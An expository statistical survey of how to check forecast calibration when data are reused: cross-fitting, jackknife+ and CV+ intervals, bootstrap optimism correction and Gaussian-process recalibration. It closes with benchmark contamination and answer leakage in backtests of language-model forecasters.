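Pooling causes no trouble if every fold evaluates the same forecast. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study a case like this. Their yes-or-no predictor is fixed in advance, but the labels come from annotators who make mistakes. If an annotator says "yes" with probability a when the truth is no and b when it is yes, the corrected label

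U = (A − a)/(b − a)

has the right average for each true label, where A is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

In cross-fitting, the evaluator estimates the error rates a and b for each fold from the other folds. Within each bin of forecast probabilities, the evaluator averages the differences between corrected labels and forecasts over all the folds, then takes the absolute value of each bin's average and adds up the results. Taking absolute values fold by fold would turn chance differences into apparent miscalibration. With five folds and a calibrated predictor, the measured miscalibration would be about √5 times as large.

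Hanada and Futami bound the distance between this estimate and the true binned calibration error. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, five folds, ten bins and two annotators with estimated rates of a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. With 95% probability, the part of the error due to the finite sample is at most 0.14. Their bound is smaller, about 0.06, when the same 10,000 cases are used to estimate both the rates and the calibration error. Reuse does little harm here because each annotator adds only two unknown numbers, and the proof covers all their possible values at once. Cross-fitting may do just as well in practice, since its bound adds up worst cases over the folds.

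The result holds only if all the folds use the same bins, fixed without looking at the data, because otherwise they estimate different quantities. The result also does not show that recalibrating separately in each fold and merging the resulting maps will produce a calibrated forecast.

### Which forecast should go into use?

Cross-fitting produces K fold models but no final model. Analysts usually get one by refitting on all the data, which leaves no held-out data to score it on. The fold models' score can be used for the final model if removing a fold changes the forecasts little enough.

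An analyst who wants forecasts that match the evaluation can draw one of the fold models at random for each new case. The expected score is then exactly θ̄, and the pooled PIT values are the right ones to check. But those values can look uniform even when each fold model's forecasts are always too high or always too low.

Averaging the fold forecasts is usually more attractive than drawing one fold model at random. For point forecasts, Fava notes that the average has an expected squared error no larger than that of a randomly drawn fold model. The same holds for averaged predictive distributions under the log score and the CRPS, because both are convex in the forecast. The cross-fitted score is therefore a cautious estimate of how well the average forecast performs.

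Fava also writes that the two squared errors are equal for yes-or-no outcomes. This is true of absolute error but not squared error. If two models assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 to an event that happens, their squared errors average 0.40, while their average forecast of 0.4 has a squared error of 0.36.

A better score does not mean that calibration carries over. In the example of the pooling trap, the average forecast gives PIT values that are uniform between 1/4 and 3/4:

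| Forecast in use | KS distance | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fold model drawn anew for each case | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| One fold model, drawn once and kept | 0.5 | 50% | 90% |
| Average of the fold forecasts | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

The variance of an average of distributions is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. Averaging therefore widens the forecasts when the models' means differ. This helps if the fold models are overconfident, but it can make calibrated ones underconfident.

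### Cross-calibration

Recalibration normally needs data that the model has not seen, and cross-fitting supplies them without a separate calibration set. The documentation page *Cross-Calibration*, from the software package causal_calibration, describes how to do this for models that predict the effect of a treatment on each individual:

1. Fit K models, each without one fold, and predict every case with the model that excluded it.
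2. Pool these predictions and fit a single recalibration map to them, for example by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases.
3. For a new case, compute the predictions of all K models, apply the map to each, and take the median.

Because the map never decreases, the median of the recalibrated predictions is the same as the recalibrated median prediction.

A single map corrects errors that the models share. If one model is too high and another is too low, the map is fitted to a mixture of their errors, much as in the pooling trap. To score the finished predictions, the evaluator needs either new data or an outer round of cross-fitting that repeats all three steps.

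The alternative is to use separate folds for fitting and recalibration. Klaassen and colleagues report that Ballinari and Bearth tried this with propensity scores and found the results unstable in small samples, because each step had too few cases. They also cite theoretical results showing that isotonic regression on pooled cross-fitted predictions converges at the same rate, n^(−1/3), as on an independent sample. These findings favour fitting one shared recalibration map when the data set is small.

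### Jackknife+ and CV+ intervals

The same fold models can produce prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage. The ordinary jackknife interval takes the prediction of the model fitted to all n cases and adds and subtracts a quantile of the leave-one-out errors. It has no coverage guarantee for general algorithms, because those errors come from models fitted to only n − 1 cases. For example, an algorithm that predicts well when fitted to 39 runs but returns nonsense when fitted to all 40 would have small leave-one-out errors and useless intervals.

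Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani introduced the jackknife+, which builds a prediction interval from the leave-one-out models without using the refit. Let m₋ᵢ be the model fitted without case i, and let Rᵢ = |yᵢ − m₋ᵢ(xᵢ)| be its absolute error on that case. At a new input x, each case i gives a lower value m₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ and an upper value m₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. With 40 runs, the engineer's 90% interval goes from the fourth smallest lower value to the 37th smallest upper value. For n cases and a 1 − α interval, these ranks are α(n + 1) rounded down and (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

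If the cases are exchangeable and the algorithm ignores their order, training-averaged coverage is at least 1 − 2α, or 80% for a nominal 90% interval. The proof compares the n observed cases and the new one in pairs, as in a tournament. For each pair, the model is fitted to all the other cases, and the case with the larger error wins. When the interval misses the new outcome, the new case wins at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its comparisons.

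Suppose s players win that often. Each loses at most α(n + 1) − 1 games. They play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves, and each of those games has at most one winner and at least one player who does not win, so

s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s(α(n + 1) − 1)

and s is less than 2α(n + 1). By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 players, so the interval misses with a probability below 2α. When removing one case barely changes the model, the jackknife+ and the ordinary jackknife nearly coincide, and coverage is usually close to 1 − α.

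CV+ replaces the n leave-one-out models with K fold models, which takes far less computing. Its training-averaged coverage is at least 1 − 2α − √(2/n). The factor of 2 comes from averaging across folds. In each fold, some share of the held-out errors is at least as large as the new case's error under that fold's model, and in large folds this share is nearly uniform between 0 and 1. The interval can miss only if the average of the K shares is at most α. The probability that an average of uniform numbers is that small is at most 2α, even if the numbers are dependent.

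This argument also works with the data held fixed. Bian and Barber, whose contrived algorithm defeated full conformal prediction, prove that CV+ has a post-data guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over data sets,

coverage ≥ 1 − 2α − √(2 ln(K/δ)/(n/K))

They also show that no such guarantee is possible for the jackknife+ without further assumptions about the algorithm. The guarantee for CV+ is weak unless the folds are large. With 10,000 cases, five folds, a nominal level of 90% and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed coverage is 74%.

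### Confidence intervals over repeated splits

A different random partition gives a different cross-fitted score. Analysts can reduce this source of variation by repeating the procedure with M partitions and averaging, but the repetitions reuse the same cases, so the usual theory for independent observations does not apply. Fava proves a central limit theorem for this situation. For an average score, it states that in large samples

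√n (θ̂ − θ̄) is approximately normal with variance V·σ²

Here θ̄ is the mean post-data score of all MK models, and σ² is the variance of a single case's score under the model that the fits approach as n grows. The factor V depends only on how the analyst splits the data. For cross-fitting it is 1, with any fixed number of folds. For M random splits that each test on a share π of the data, it is

V = (1/M)(1/π + M − 1)

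The table applies this to 1,000 cases and intervals with 90% coverage:

| Procedure | Cases used to build each model | Standard error of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One split, testing on 20% | 800 | 2.1 points |
| Ten such splits, drawn independently | 800 | 1.1 points |
| Two-fold cross-fitting | 500 | 0.95 points |
| Five-fold cross-fitting | 800 | 0.95 points |

With 1,000 cases, five-fold cross-fitting builds each model from 800 of them, yet its estimate is as precise as one from an independent test set of 1,000. Repeating the procedure with new random splits does not change the large-sample variance, but it makes two analysts with the same data more likely to reach the same conclusion. Fava recommends using few folds and as many repetitions as computing time allows.

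The main condition is that the fitted model's score on a new case converges to some limit as n grows. The limit need not be the truth, and the convergence may be arbitrarily slow. The number of folds must stay fixed, so the theorem does not cover leave-one-out.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Bates and colleagues that the usual cross-validation intervals are often far too narrow. But their worst example had far more predictors than observations, so a fitted model may be far from its large-sample limit. They also measured coverage of a different target, the error of the refitted model. For someone with few data, their simulations are a better guide than a large-sample theorem.

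The theorem applies poorly to Gaussian-process interpolation. As runs accumulate, both the errors and the intervals shrink towards zero, so the interval at a given input may keep switching between containing the true value and missing it. The CRPS converges to zero for every case, which makes σ² zero and the normal approximation useless.

Comparing two models can fail for the same reason. Suppose an analyst compares a random forest's forecasts with the sample mean, and the predictors have no predictive value. Both methods approach the same forecast, the difference between their scores shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the usual confidence interval may contain the true difference less often than stated. Fava instead compares each fold model's score on its own fold with the sample mean's score on all the data. These differences do not shrink faster than 1/√n, because the two scores use different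 sets of cases. Fava then combines the differences, allowing for their correlations, to test whether any fold model beats the sample mean.

One application used household data from Ghana to predict which families would be below the poverty line 13 years later. Repeated cross-fitting detected predictive power better than earlier methods, both in these data and in simulations.

### Does it beat a plain split in practice?

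*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (Wang, Yu and Ming, 2026) compares reuse, splitting and cross-fitting. Its method recalibrates a classifier in two stages. A first calibrator adjusts the probabilities for all cases, and the second stage mixes the adjusted probabilities with the label frequencies among similar cases. The mixing weight depends on how well the first calibrator appears to do on nearby labelled cases.

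In the comparison, the first calibrator was a flexible decision tree and there were 200 labelled cases. One version used all 200 for both stages, another gave half to each, and a third used five-fold cross-fitting to get the first calibrator's predictions for the second stage. The results are averages over 20 random repetitions:

| Use of the 200 labelled cases | Calibration error (ECE) | Log score | Accuracy |
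|---|---|---|---|
| All reused in both stages | 0.332 | 1.388 | 64.9% |
| Half for each stage | 0.096 | 0.620 | 68.2% |
| Five-fold cross-fitting | 0.076 | 0.595 | 70.2% |

Direct reuse fails because a flexible tree looks nearly perfect on the labels it was fitted to, so the second stage corrects it very little. Most of the improvement comes simply from separating the stages. Cross-fitting lowers calibration error by a further 0.020 compared with the half split. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions (0.030 for the half split and 0.021 for cross-fitting), but over 20 repetitions it is still unlikely to be due to chance.

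The experiment tests how to train a calibrator, not how to score one. For new cases, Wang and colleagues refit the first calibrator on all 200 labelled cases, so the final forecasts rely on a calibrator that was not used to train the second stage.

Lee and colleagues found no such benefit for scoring. One of their tests splits the validation data in half to check whether a fixed classifier is calibrated. From one half, it takes the forecasts for cases that belong to a given class. In the other half, it draws an artificial label for each case from that case's forecast, then takes the forecasts for cases labelled with the same class. If the classifier is calibrated, the two sets of forecasts have the same distribution. The cross-fitted version repeats the comparison with the halves swapped and averages the two test statistics.

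In simulations, the swap did not noticeably improve the test's ability to detect miscalibration. A test that used all the validation data without splitting did better than the split version. The classifier was fixed before the validation data arrived, so splitting was not needed to avoid testing it on data used to fit it.

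## When is reusing the data safe enough?

Analysts who reuse data usually know that reuse biases the check, but they argue that the bias may be too small to justify splitting the data. Pion and Vazquez reasoned this way after the Hartmann6 experiment, because they considered any loss of accuracy relative to the standard Gaussian process undesirable. Clinical researchers often go further and advise against splitting small data sets.

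Some forms of reuse come with mathematical guarantees, but these cover the forecasts and rarely the scores that an analyst computes on the same data.

### Stable fits

An algorithm is stable if adding or removing one training case barely changes its forecasts. Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, measure the average change in the prediction at a new input X when the training set grows from n cases to n + r:

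βᵣ = E|mₙ(X) − mₙ₊ᵣ(X)|

Here mₙ is the model fitted to n cases, and ordinary stability means β₁ is small. For the mean of ten measurements with noise variance 1, an eleventh measurement changes the prediction by 0.08 on average.

For general algorithms, jackknife+ intervals have no post-data guarantee. Liang and Barber prove that stable algorithms do get one if the analyst widens the interval by a small amount γ at each end. With probability at least 1 − 3δ − t over data sets, the share of new cases outside the interval is below

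α + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2 min(n, r))) + 2t, with t = (2βᵣ/γ)^(1/3)

where βᵣ now starts from n − 1 cases. The proof imagines r further cases that the analyst does not have:

1. The share of these cases that fall outside the interval would be close to the post-data miscoverage, just as with a real test set.
2. Now leave out each of the n + r cases in turn, fit a model to all the others and record its error on the missing case. These errors are exchangeable, so those of the imagined cases are distributed like those of the original ones.
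3. The analyst's actual leave-one-out models use n − 1 cases instead of n + r − 1. If the algorithm is stable, both sets of models make nearly the same predictions. The actual leave-one-out errors, and the actual errors on the imagined cases, are therefore close to the errors in step 2.
4. It follows that the leave-one-out errors can stand in for fresh ones. Only slightly more than a share α of the imagined cases fall outside the widened interval, and by step 1 the same holds for new cases in general.

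Step 1 requires a large r and step 3 requires a small βᵣ, so stability to removing a single case is not quite enough for a finite sample. It is enough in the limit of infinite sample size, because βᵣ is at most the sum of r single-case changes. In simulations with 500 cases, Liang and Barber found that βᵣ was well below this sum for ridge regression, decision trees and random forests, but close to it for nearest-neighbour averages.

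The guarantee is loose. With 10,000 measurements of one quantity and normal errors, nominal 90% jackknife+ intervals almost always have coverage between 89% and 91%. A sharper version of the theorem needs no widening and uses the probability of a large change instead of the average change. It guarantees that, with 90% probability, coverage is at least about 79%.

Training errors remain misleading even when the fit is stable. In the regression with 50 cases, 20 coefficients and normally distributed predictors, removing a case typically changes the prediction by 0.16σ at a new input but by 0.56σ at the removed case, because the model is no longer fitted to that case's outcome. Liang and Barber point out that if the change at the removed case were also small, analysts could build intervals directly from training errors and would not need conformal methods or cross-validation.

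Ordinary algorithms can be unstable too. If the same regression has 25 cases instead of 50, removing one typically changes its prediction at a new input by 1.3σ. In simulations by Bian and Barber, full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ had poor post-data coverage in linear regression precisely when the number of predictors was close to the number of cases.

Ridge regression, nearest-neighbour averages and bagging (averaging models fitted to random subsets of the data) are provably stable when the outcomes or predictions are bounded. Most modern algorithms have no such proof, and testing them on data cannot replace one. Liang and Barber cite a theorem by Kim and Barber that any test able to certify stability without assumptions has little more power than random guessing. Refitting the model without a few cases is still worthwhile, because a large change in the forecasts is a clear warning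 of instability.

The theorem is poorly suited to Gaussian-process interpolation. The version without widening requires random outcomes with a density, but the outputs of a deterministic simulation aren't random. The widening γ must also be small compared with the intervals, which shrink as runs accumulate. Pion and Vazquez suggest that stability might keep their conformal method approximately calibrated when the hyperparameters change little between samples, but they don't prove it.

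### Histogram binning without a split

Histogram binning chooses bin boundaries and then estimates the event rate in each bin. Earlier guarantees required separate data for each step. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) prove in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* that the same data can be used for both steps.

Suppose we split 101 cases into two bins at the 51st smallest score. Once we know that boundary, the 50 cases below it are distributed like 50 independent new cases with scores below it. Their outcomes are therefore independent yes-or-no draws with the bin's true event rate, as they would be if other data had set the boundary. The same reasoning applies to the 50 cases above the boundary, but not to the boundary case itself.

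With B bins of k cases each, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. In every bin at once, the forecast differs from the true event rate by at most

√(ln(2B/δ)/(2(k − 1))) + 1/k

The last term allows for the boundary cases, which the original method includes in the averages. This is a post-data guarantee, and its only assumptions about the distribution of the data are that the cases are independent and the scores are continuous.

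The table uses ten bins and δ = 0.1. Its last column gives the average real error if the true event rate is 1/2 in every bin.

| Cases per bin | Calibration error on the same cases | Guaranteed limit on new cases | Average real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.088 |
| 290 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.013 |

As before, the error on the same cases is always zero. The guarantee depends only on the number of bins and cases, so the analyst can calculate it before seeing any outcome.

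Avoiding the split also helps in practice. On a credit-default data set, Gupta and Ramdas calibrated a model using 1,000 cases and ten bins. When they used all 1,000 cases for both steps, about 79% of test cases were in bins with an error of at most 0.05, compared with about 63% when they split the cases in half.

This freedom does not extend to the model that produces the scores, which Gupta and Ramdas assume was fitted to other data. Their experiment used 15,000 separate cases to fit it. Suppose instead that a classifier has memorized 1,000 coin flips, half of them heads, and gives every head a high score and every tail a low one. Two bins built from the same flips would forecast a 0% and a 100% chance of heads, when the true chance is 50%.

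### From the sample to a new case

Allen and colleagues start from forecasts that are calibrated in-sample, meaning calibrated for a case drawn at random from the data used to build them. If the new case and the n observed ones are exchangeable, the new case is like a random draw from all n + 1, so a forecast built from all n + 1 cases would be calibrated for it.

Building that forecast requires the new outcome, which the analyst does not know. The analyst can instead add the new case with a candidate outcome, build the forecast, and repeat this for every possible outcome. The lowest and highest resulting probabilities form a band that contains the calibrated forecast.

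For example, suppose the analyst groups days by their weather conditions, and 12 of the 19 earlier days in tomorrow's group had at most 10 mm of rain. Including tomorrow, either 12 or 13 of 20 days will have had at most 10 mm, so the band runs from 60% to 65%. Some forecast inside the band is guaranteed to be auto-calibrated on average over data sets. The guarantee does not specify which forecast, and it does not cover calibration for the analyst's particular data set.

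In-sample calibration alone is worth very little here, because every way of grouping the cases achieves it, as Allen and colleagues show. Putting all the days in one group achieves it, even though the resulting forecast ignores the weather conditions. So does giving each day its own group, which is essentially what interpolation does. A Gaussian process is therefore perfectly auto-calibrated on the runs used to fit it. If the engineer adds a new run with a candidate output, the forecast there becomes that candidate, whatever it is. The band then extends from 0 to 1 at every value and excludes nothing.

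This problem is visible in the thickness of the band but not in the in-sample score. With k earlier cases in a group, the thickness is 1/(k + 1). Allen and colleagues also allow for procedures whose parameters are estimated on separate data, and they chose the groups that way in their binning experiments.

### The bootstrap correction for optimism

Clinical studies often have a few hundred patients and many candidate predictors. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for researchers, argues that randomly splitting a dataset wastes data and statistical power. In a small study, both parts may be inadequate, while in a large one, overfitting is a minor risk. Researchers may also be tempted to repeat the split until they like the result. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a systematic review, calls random splitting "weak and inefficient" and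 prefers the bootstrap, which can account for optimism from the whole model-building process.

The method estimates how much a model's performance drops outside its own training data, then subtracts that drop from the apparent performance A:

1. Draw n cases from the original n at random, with replacement.
2. Repeat every modelling step on this bootstrap sample, including the selection of predictors.
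3. Measure the new model's performance on its own bootstrap sample, Aⱼ, and on the original data, Tⱼ.
4. Repeat this R times, often several hundred, and compute

optimism = (1/R) Σⱼ (Aⱼ − Tⱼ)

corrected performance = A − optimism

The refitting in step 2 is essential. If the analyst only applies the original model to the bootstrap samples, Aⱼ averages to A, Tⱼ equals A, and the estimated optimism is about zero.

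The correction is accurate for a simple model that predicts a new measurement with the mean of ten earlier ones. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and performance is measured by squared error. Averaged over data sets, the apparent error is 0.90. The bootstrap means have an error of 0.81 on their own samples and 0.99 on the original data, so the optimism is −0.18 (negative because lower errors are better). Subtracting this from the apparent error gives a corrected error of 1.08, close to the true error of 1.10 on a new measurement.

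The correction fails for models that reproduce their training data, because the original data in step 3 are not fresh. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original cases, so the new model is tested mostly on cases it was trained on. Suppose a Gaussian process reproduces its training data, so its apparent coverage is 100%, but its 90% intervals cover only 70% of new outputs. Each bootstrap model covers all of the 63% of cases it was trained on and, if it is about as good as the original, 70% of the rest. The corrected coverage is therefore about 89%, and the intervals look almost perfectly calibrated.

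Random forests, which average many decision trees, can come close to reproducing their training data. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* used random forests to predict suicide risk, a rare outcome, and found the bootstrap correction inaccurate. It recommends using the correction cautiously in similar settings and comparing it with cross-validation. Smaller discrepancies also occur with regression models. In the study of heart failure in children, the bootstrap gave a more favourable calibration slope than leave-one-out.

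*Beyond AUC*, a review of prediction models in oncology, warns that the standard bootstrap can still overestimate performance in small samples and suggests the 0.632+ estimator as an alternative. This estimator averages the apparent error and the error on cases left out of each bootstrap sample, giving more weight to the left-out cases when the model overfits more. For a classifier that memorizes coin flips, the standard correction gives an error rate of 18%, while the 0.632+ estimator gives the correct 50%.

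Even an accurate correction measures average performance across training sets. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* states that internal validation assesses the process used to fit a model, not the model itself.

### BCR-GP: recalibration from leave-one-out errors

Pion and Vazquez developed a method for Gaussian processes that reuses every run and has no distribution-free guarantee. They call it BCR-GP, for Bayesian-calibrated residuals. It keeps the predicted mean m(x) and replaces the normal distribution around it with one fitted to the standardized leave-one-out errors. The new distribution has a density proportional to

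exp(−(|e|/λ)ᵃ)

where e is the standardized error, λ sets the width and a sets the weight of the tails. A value of a = 2 gives a normal distribution, and smaller values give heavier tails. If G is the fitted distribution function, the new forecast is

F(z | x) = G((z − m(x))/s(x))

With few runs, many (λ, a) pairs fit the errors about equally well. The method therefore draws several thousand pairs from their Bayesian posterior and selects one using either of two rules. The variance rule picks a pair whose variance exceeds that of most other draws, for example 90% of them at a tolerance of 0.1. The KS rule picks the pair whose distribution is closest, in KS distance, to nearly all the others. Both rules wrongly assume that the leave-one-out errors are independent, so the safety margin may be larger or smaller than intended.

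The benchmark used six test functions with 20 runs per input dimension. It used the same runs to fit the hyperparameters by maximum likelihood, so the conformal methods lost their exact guarantees as well. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals on 4,000 independent test points, averaged over 100 repetitions. BCR-GP uses the variance rule with a tolerance of 0.1, and the last column shows results for the conformal method based on ranks of leave-one-out errors.

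| Test function | Runs | Plain Gaussian process | BCR-GP | Jackknife+ | Full conformal | Rank-based conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 40 | 85% | 89% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Branin | 40 | 100% | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Hartmann3 | 60 | 93% | 92% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Ackley | 80 | 90% | 92% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Dixon–Price | 80 | 87% | 90% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Rosenbrock | 120 | 85% | 89% | 87% | 86% | 86% |

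The plain Gaussian process missed the target coverage by 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for BCR-GP and 1.8 for the jackknife+. Recalibration helped most where the original intervals were far off. On Ackley, where the original coverage was already right, every method made it slightly worse.

The choice of rule matters about as much as the choice of method. BCR-GP's coverage ranged from 91% to 96% with a tolerance of 0.01, and from 86% to 91% with the KS rule.

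The reported widths are harder to interpret. BCR-GP multiplies all the original interval widths by one common factor, so within a single repetition, widening the intervals cannot lower coverage. Yet on Branin, its coverage was lower than the plain Gaussian process's even though its intervals were 1.81 times as wide on average. A few repetitions with extremely wide intervals could explain this.

The KS distances on the test points show that having only two parameters helps. With the KS rule, BCR-GP reduced the distance from 0.24 to 0.11 on Branin and from 0.16 to 0.09 on Hartmann3, and left it at 0.06 on Rosenbrock. The rank-based method, which uses each error as a separate step of the distribution, increased the distance on Rosenbrock from 0.06 to 0.08. An empirical distribution built from 120 independent errors would have an average KS distance of about 0.08, so noise of this size can outweigh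 the improvement when the original forecasts are already good.

### Three conditions for reuse

Reuse works best when the data determine few parameters. BCR-GP estimates two parameters from 40 or more errors, and binning needs hundreds of cases for each rate it estimates. The tuning bias in conformal prediction was also small for methods that adjust a single number.

The fit must also be stable, meaning that a model fitted without one case or one fold behaves like the model in use. Random inputs help, but they are not enough when the model has nearly as many coefficients as cases. The earlier example with runs at x = 1, 2, …, 20 fails this condition.

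Finally, the bias must be much smaller than the miscalibration the analyst needs to detect. In the regression example with 50 cases, the plug-in intervals' coverage differs by 13 percentage points between training and fresh outcomes, so checking coverage on the training data cannot show whether it is 80% or 90%. With 5,000 cases, the intervals cover 90.1% of training outcomes and 89.9% of fresh ones, a difference smaller than the standard error of measured coverage, which is 0.4 percentage points. An analyst looking for a ten-point shortfall could then safely use the training data, but for interpolation, adding runs never makes this safe.

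## What if nobody knows which data a model was trained on?

To judge whether reusing data is safe, an analyst has to know which cases were used to fit the model. People who evaluate large language models usually don't know this, because developers train the models on huge collections of web text and rarely publish those collections. A test question may therefore have been in the training text together with its answer.

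### How test questions reach a model

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a tool that searches web-scale text collections for exact matches. In DCLM-baseline, a large training corpus, the tool flagged 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. An exact search misses close copies. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU questions reworded to refer to their subject indirectly. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on average and by almost 20 in law and ethics, although part of the drop may be because indirect questions are harder.

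Public benchmarks influence models even when they stay out of the training text, because developers repeatedly use the same test set to compare versions and keep the one that scores best. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, show how this can favour the wrong version. They trained a language model on mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on a separate test, which was 75.6% after three passes through the data and 76.4% after ten. A developer who looked only at accuracy would pick the later version, but its log score on the reference solutions was worse by about 1.5 per token (a word or part of a word), and its calibration was also worse.

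Contamination may not matter much if the goal is only to rank models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 models' results on original and paraphrased questions and found that contamination raised scores but rarely changed rankings. Calibration estimates are more vulnerable because they compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, which contamination inflates.

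### What memorised answers do to measured calibration

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer on an old benchmark. It has memorised three quarters of the answers, so it gets those right, and it gets 60% of the rest right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. On new questions it is still 90% confident but only 60% accurate, and the ECE is 0.30.

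If the model is instead fully confident in the answers it has memorised, they fall into a separate bin with no calibration error, which lowers the overall ECE. With 27.7% of answers memorised, an ECE of 0.30 on new questions would appear as 0.22 on the benchmark.

Contamination can also bias the measurement in the other direction. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) used a 2015 benchmark that is almost certainly in the training data of leading models. The paper argues that this probably inflates the models' confidence, and that its findings of overconfidence are therefore conservative. That follows only if memorisation raises accuracy more than confidence. If memorisation raises only confidence, the benchmark overstates how overconfident the models are on new questions.

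High confidence alone does not show that a model remembers the answer. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), a DeepSeek model forecast whether cancer trials would be completed, and gave exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of them. Its Brier score (average squared error) was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 it would have scored by always forecasting the base rate.

Few experiments compare models' calibration, rather than just their accuracy, on seen and unseen questions. One of the closest is in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave 11 models 751 questions whose answers they might have memorised from official US actuarial data. The researchers looked for signs of memorisation in the models' written reasoning and found none in 4,188 of the 8,261 responses. The models were still overconfident in those responses, so memorisation does not explain all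 of the overconfidence. However, a model can use remembered data without mentioning it.

In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) controlled exposure by putting 50 questions from each of five benchmarks into the training data and keeping 950 out. They then varied how strongly training rewarded confident predictions. Rewarding confidence more strongly raised accuracy on the seen questions but barely changed it on the others. They report that the ECE did not get worse, so extra memorisation does not always harm calibration.

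### How answers leak into tests on past events

Forecasting real events is the clearest case, because every outcome has a date. The best test is to collect forecasts and wait, but that can take months or years. Researchers therefore often run a backtest, asking a model to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways the answers can leak.

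The most direct way for a model to learn the outcomes it will be tested on is through its training data. Evaluators try to prevent this by using only events after the model's cutoff date, when its training data supposedly end. But developers publish cutoff dates as a guide for users, and later stages of training can add newer information. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

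Search results can also reveal later events. Many forecasting systems search the web, and date filters are unreliable because pages change after publication. One search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can give hints, because today's search engines favor topics that later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

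Even a low leakage rate can affect many forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a backtest in which an AI system scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster scored 0.111. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If each forecast used 20 results and the leaks were spread at random, about 28% of forecasts would have had at least one leak in their results.

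The choice of questions can also give answers away. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the evaluator already knows the answer in 2025, it must be "no". They found that at least 3.8% of questions in one benchmark and 10% in another could be answered this way. Questions that researchers write from old news reports have a different bias, because newspapers rarely report that nothing happened. On one such benchmark, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the answers right.

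Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 201 questions that resolved before all the models' cutoffs and 276 that resolved after them.

| Forecasters | Brier score, earlier questions | Brier score, later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Human community | 0.232 | 0.243 |

The human scores suggest that the two sets were about equally difficult. On the later questions, the models did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Instructing them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed only 48% of the gap between their scores on the two sets. With this instruction, about 98% of the written reasoning contained no visible reference to later events, so inspecting it would have missed most of the leakage.

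### How much does a leak improve the score?

A gap in scores between questions from before and after the cutoff doesn't measure leakage by itself. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four of them still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd. Models know more of the background to events close to their cutoff, which could explain part of the gap that Li and colleagues found. But Li and colleagues also saw sharp jumps at the different cutoffs of two models, whereas background knowledge should fade gradually.

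Zhang and Stadie then planted leaks of known size. They trained two copies of one model on the same text, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

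They model partial recall as a pull towards the outcome Y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not:

P = (1 − w)P₀ + wY

Here P₀ is the forecast the model would make without recalling the outcome, and w is the strength of the recall. Recall multiplies the error by 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)², so a recall strength of one half cuts the Brier score by three quarters.

Calibration does not follow the same rule. Suppose events with an honest forecast of 70% happen 70% of the time. With w = 0.5, the model forecasts 85% for the events that happen and 35% for those that don't. All the 85% forecasts come true and none of the 35% ones do, so the forecasts look too cautious. The table also includes a model whose honest forecast for the same events is 90%.

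| Honest forecast | Brier score, honest | Brier score, w = 0.5 | ECE, honest | ECE, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The leak makes both models look far more accurate, but it also makes the calibrated model look miscalibrated and barely changes the overconfident model's ECE. Studies that report only Brier scores therefore do not show how leakage affects calibration.

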